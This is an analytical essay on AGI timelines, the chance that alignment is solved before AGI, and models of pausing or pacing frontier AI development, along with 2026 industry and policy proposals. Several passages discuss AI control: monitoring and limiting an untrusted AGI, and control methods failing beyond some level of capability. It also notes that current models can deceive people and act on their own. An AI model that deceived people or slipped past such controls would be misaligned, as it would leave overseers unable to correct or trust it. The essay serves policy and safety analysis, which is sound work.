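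| Share of all the cases in which alignment comes first | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| Gain from 10% faster alignment research | 0.6 points | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Gain from one more year | 3.1 points | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |

The weights depend on the action and on the situation of the person taking it. A researcher who can make the whole field slightly faster should plan mainly for the 15-year case, because the improvement would have the most time to accumulate. Someone working to delay AGI should give most weight to the two-year case, because an extra year matters most when few remain. A student who needs four more years of training can do nothing if AGI arrives in two years, while an experienced official might have the most influence in that case, before other people have prepared.

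AGI tends to come later in the cases where alignment is solved first. With the five-year exponential forecast, the mean wait for AGI is 7.2 years overall, but in those cases it is 12.4 years if c_S is 27 and 14.1 years if c_S is 325. This happens because, when a solution is unlikely, its chance is nearly proportional to the time available. Relative to its original probability, a date 20 years away then appears among the successes ten times as often as a date two years away. Weighting an exponential distribution by time exactly doubles its mean. For any other forecast, the new mean is the old one plus the variance divided by the old mean, so the mean doesn't change if the forecaster is certain of the AGI date.

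Some people conclude that alignment researchers should plan on these longer timelines. They argue that alignment work is useful only in worlds where someone finds a solution, and that a project designed for a two-year deadline may be useless in most of those worlds. Imagining such a world also helps identify what success would have required. If alignment succeeds because governments delayed AGI by ten years, someone must have started building support for the delay long before it began.

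The case against planning on success is stronger. Many successful worlds would have succeeded anyway, so an extra researcher makes less difference there than one would infer from the success rate. In the table, the 15-year case accounts for 61% of the successes but only 53% of the benefit of faster research. The gap is much larger if alignment is so easy in some worlds that the field is almost sure to solve it. Planning on success may also tempt people to relax, but under the five-year forecast AGI still has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and the work to gain more time has to happen in those years. Weighting each arrival date by the difference one can make keeps the useful part of the argument without assuming success. Decisions unrelated to alignment, such as how much to save for retirement, should be based on the ordinary forecast.

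### Responses that leave AI's pace alone

If the race probability is low, one response is to change what automated researchers work on. AI may soon do more research in a year than people have done in decades, so even a small shift towards safety could outweigh all safety work to date. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, cites an experiment on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. The report proposes that the government define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. The government would then give companies that cross those thresholds incentives to move computing power and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing AI.

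The main objection is that regulators may be unable to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, expects most research to be a mix of both. To address this, it proposes requiring companies to spend at least a set share of their computing power, such as 25%, on safety research and to publish the results. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would then be giving the improvements to its rivals. But publication might also discourage companies from running safety experiments on their newest systems, which matter most.

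Another response is to choose work that produces results quickly. Under the five-year forecast, there is a 76% chance that AGI has not arrived after two years and a 25% chance after ten. If a project is useful only when it finishes before AGI, a ten-year project has to be about three times as valuable as a two-year one to be an equally good choice. Short projects also let researchers respond to each new generation of models. But a full solution may need slow theoretical work, which a field that always picks two-year projects may never do. That work would be most useful if AGI takes 15 years, which is also the case in which speeding up the field helps most.

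People can also aim for safety without a full solution. The 2022 Metaculus forecasts are a good argument for this, because they implied that most good outcomes would come without anyone solving the control problem before AGI. Developers might monitor the first AGI closely, limit what it can access, and use it only for tasks where they can check the results.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains the weakness of this approach with a model from Carlsmith. Each developer has a safety range, the most capable AI it could handle safely, and a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built. Development is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. Most researchers admit that methods for controlling an untrusted AI work only up to some level of capability. When a developer's AI approaches that level, the developer has to stop or find a better method. Tests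 that detect danger are of little use if the company would continue anyway, so safety without a full solution depends on the ability to slow down when necessary.

### The case for slowing AI down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known current argument for using that ability soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have done much with the time. The models of that period could not deceive people or act on their own in any sustained way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of more capable systems. Today's models can do both, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

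The elapsed-time prior can show how productive alignment research would have to be for this argument to hold. With c_S = 325 and AGI five years away, an ordinary extra year adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a solution. To add ten points, the year would have to produce about 37 years' worth of research at the historical rate. With c_S = 27, about four years' worth would be enough. Someone who accepts the low first-trial probability can therefore support a short delay for its effect on the race only if they believe alignment research is now many times more productive than it used to be. Access to much better models is a reason to believe this, but nobody has measured the difference in productivity.

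Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing gives alignment researchers less time with each generation of AI. They are replying to one of the main arguments for racing, which is that alignment research depends on having advanced AI to study, so slowing AI also slows alignment. If a race makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each model and use it as a research assistant before a new one replaces it. They therefore reach every capability level knowing less than they would have without the race.

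Both sides can be partly right. In the earlier example, where useful experiments are possible only in the last two years before AGI, postponing the start of those two years would not improve the odds. Stretching them to four years would raise the chance of a solution from 7% to 13% with c_S = 27. The objection is therefore a reason to slow down once useful models exist, rather than to delay their arrival.

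The other problem with halting is that rivals could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could gain about a year by halting alone. An international agreement might provide several years or even decades, but it would take longer to arrange and be harder to enforce.

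### Counting partial progress

The race probability treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, so a year of research that falls short of a solution counts for nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) accounts for partial progress. In its model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, and each addition lowers the danger of every later AI system by some percentage.

The model covers the period from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, running an AI system adds risk every month, and training a more capable one adds risk with each gain in capability. A pause stops only the risk from training. Risk rises steeply with capability, so three quarters of it falls in the last three months.

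Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. The effect of a one-year pause at the start follows in four steps:

1. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to a total of 1.386.
2. In the model, a month of safety research at its usual 5% of computing power lowers all later hazard by 8.3%. Twelve months leave 35.6% of it.
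3. The starting system keeps running during the pause, which adds 0.018.
4. The new total is 0.356 × 1.386 + 0.018 = 0.511, which gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

A more ambitious plan does much better. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original development path a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, that path now takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer uses the rest for safety research. Catastrophe risk falls to 2% if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and to 8% if it is only 69% as productive. Customers get no service until the 30 months are over, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

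The model allows a delay of at most twelve months, because a rival might take the lead after that. It also caps the combined danger from three companies at about 5% a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI system would be 57 times as dangerous as this cap allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can stay within both limits.

These results depend heavily on the 8.3% figure, which nobody has measured. Gan chose it so that the one-year pause would give a 40% risk, the AI Futures Project's guess for what a good system of risk limits could achieve. The calculation is therefore not evidence that the guess is right. If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the same calculation would give a 57% risk instead of 40%. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to 76%, because the starting system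 would run for another year.

In the race model, one extra year adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a solution at c_S = 325, while in Gan's basic example it removes 35 points of risk. The race model fits best if alignment needs a missing idea, without which the rest of the work offers little protection, and Gan's model fits best if researchers make AI safer by finding and fixing one fault after another. Most people would expect some of each, so the value of an extra year probably lies in the very wide range between the two figures.

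The models also differ on when to pause. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when more capable AI can help with the research, and the research-clock example above supports this. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year's pause is at the start, when waiting is safe and the lessons can protect every later system. Pausing then and moving capability researchers' computing power to safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early lessons stop applying, the best time to start is the tenth month. In either case, after about month 16 or 17, the AI already running is so dangerous that another month of research adds more risk than it removes.

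### Why competing companies go faster

A company may accept that slower development would be safer and still refuse to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to three companies that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Each company bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates but keeps all the benefit of finishing earlier, including a better chance of winning the prize.

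These incentives determine how much safety a company demands in return for a month of delay. Under a single rule for the whole industry, another month would be acceptable if it lowered the total hazard by 0.0025. A competing company would require a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as large, mostly because of the prize.

| Three companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
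| No prize for being early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, the risk depends much more on how companies use an extra year than on whether they get one. The common rule in the table limits how much computing power goes to capability research and keeps safety's share at 5%. With a 12-month limit on delay, it takes 30 months and leaves a 47% risk. Learning first and developing later also takes 30 months, but leaves only a 2% risk at the same assumed productivity.

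A speed limit is still needed even if companies must do more safety research. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing companies would cut service to customers and raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Publishing every capability discovery immediately would remove the incentive to race, since nobody could get ahead, but foreign rivals would also receive the discoveries.

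Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would finish in 18 months, so the model cannot show how much of the real pace is due to competition. The modeled companies also ignore income from customers along the way, which might make real companies less willing to put everything into research. The direction of the result depends less on these choices, because a company that bears part of a risk and keeps all of a reward will usually go faster than the group would want.

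### Pacing proposals in December 2026

Slowing AI has become a mainstream proposal within the industry. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September requires safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed.

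Several stronger proposals are now under discussion:

- Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and may lengthen the wait.
- Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that it would use regulation to protect established companies.
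- OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.
- Members of Congress have put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe as sharing a similar structure.

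None of these is a full pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. That approach suits a forecaster who is very unsure of c_S, since it keeps a slowdown possible without imposing one yet. It works badly if AGI is two years away and the government needs three years to prepare.

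Limits on AI that improves itself also need a workable definition of self-improvement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a company's training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear definition, companies could keep doing most of what the rule was meant to slow.

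Suppose AGI is otherwise five years away, a company builds four more generations of models before then, and the waiting period for each generation delays AGI by its full length. Four waits of 14 days would raise the chance of solving alignment first by 0.4 percentage points if c_S is 27, or by 0.05 points if it is 325. Four waits of 90 days add up to almost a year and would raise the chance by nearly 2.6 points or 0.3 points. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a company can keep using its older models for research while it waits.
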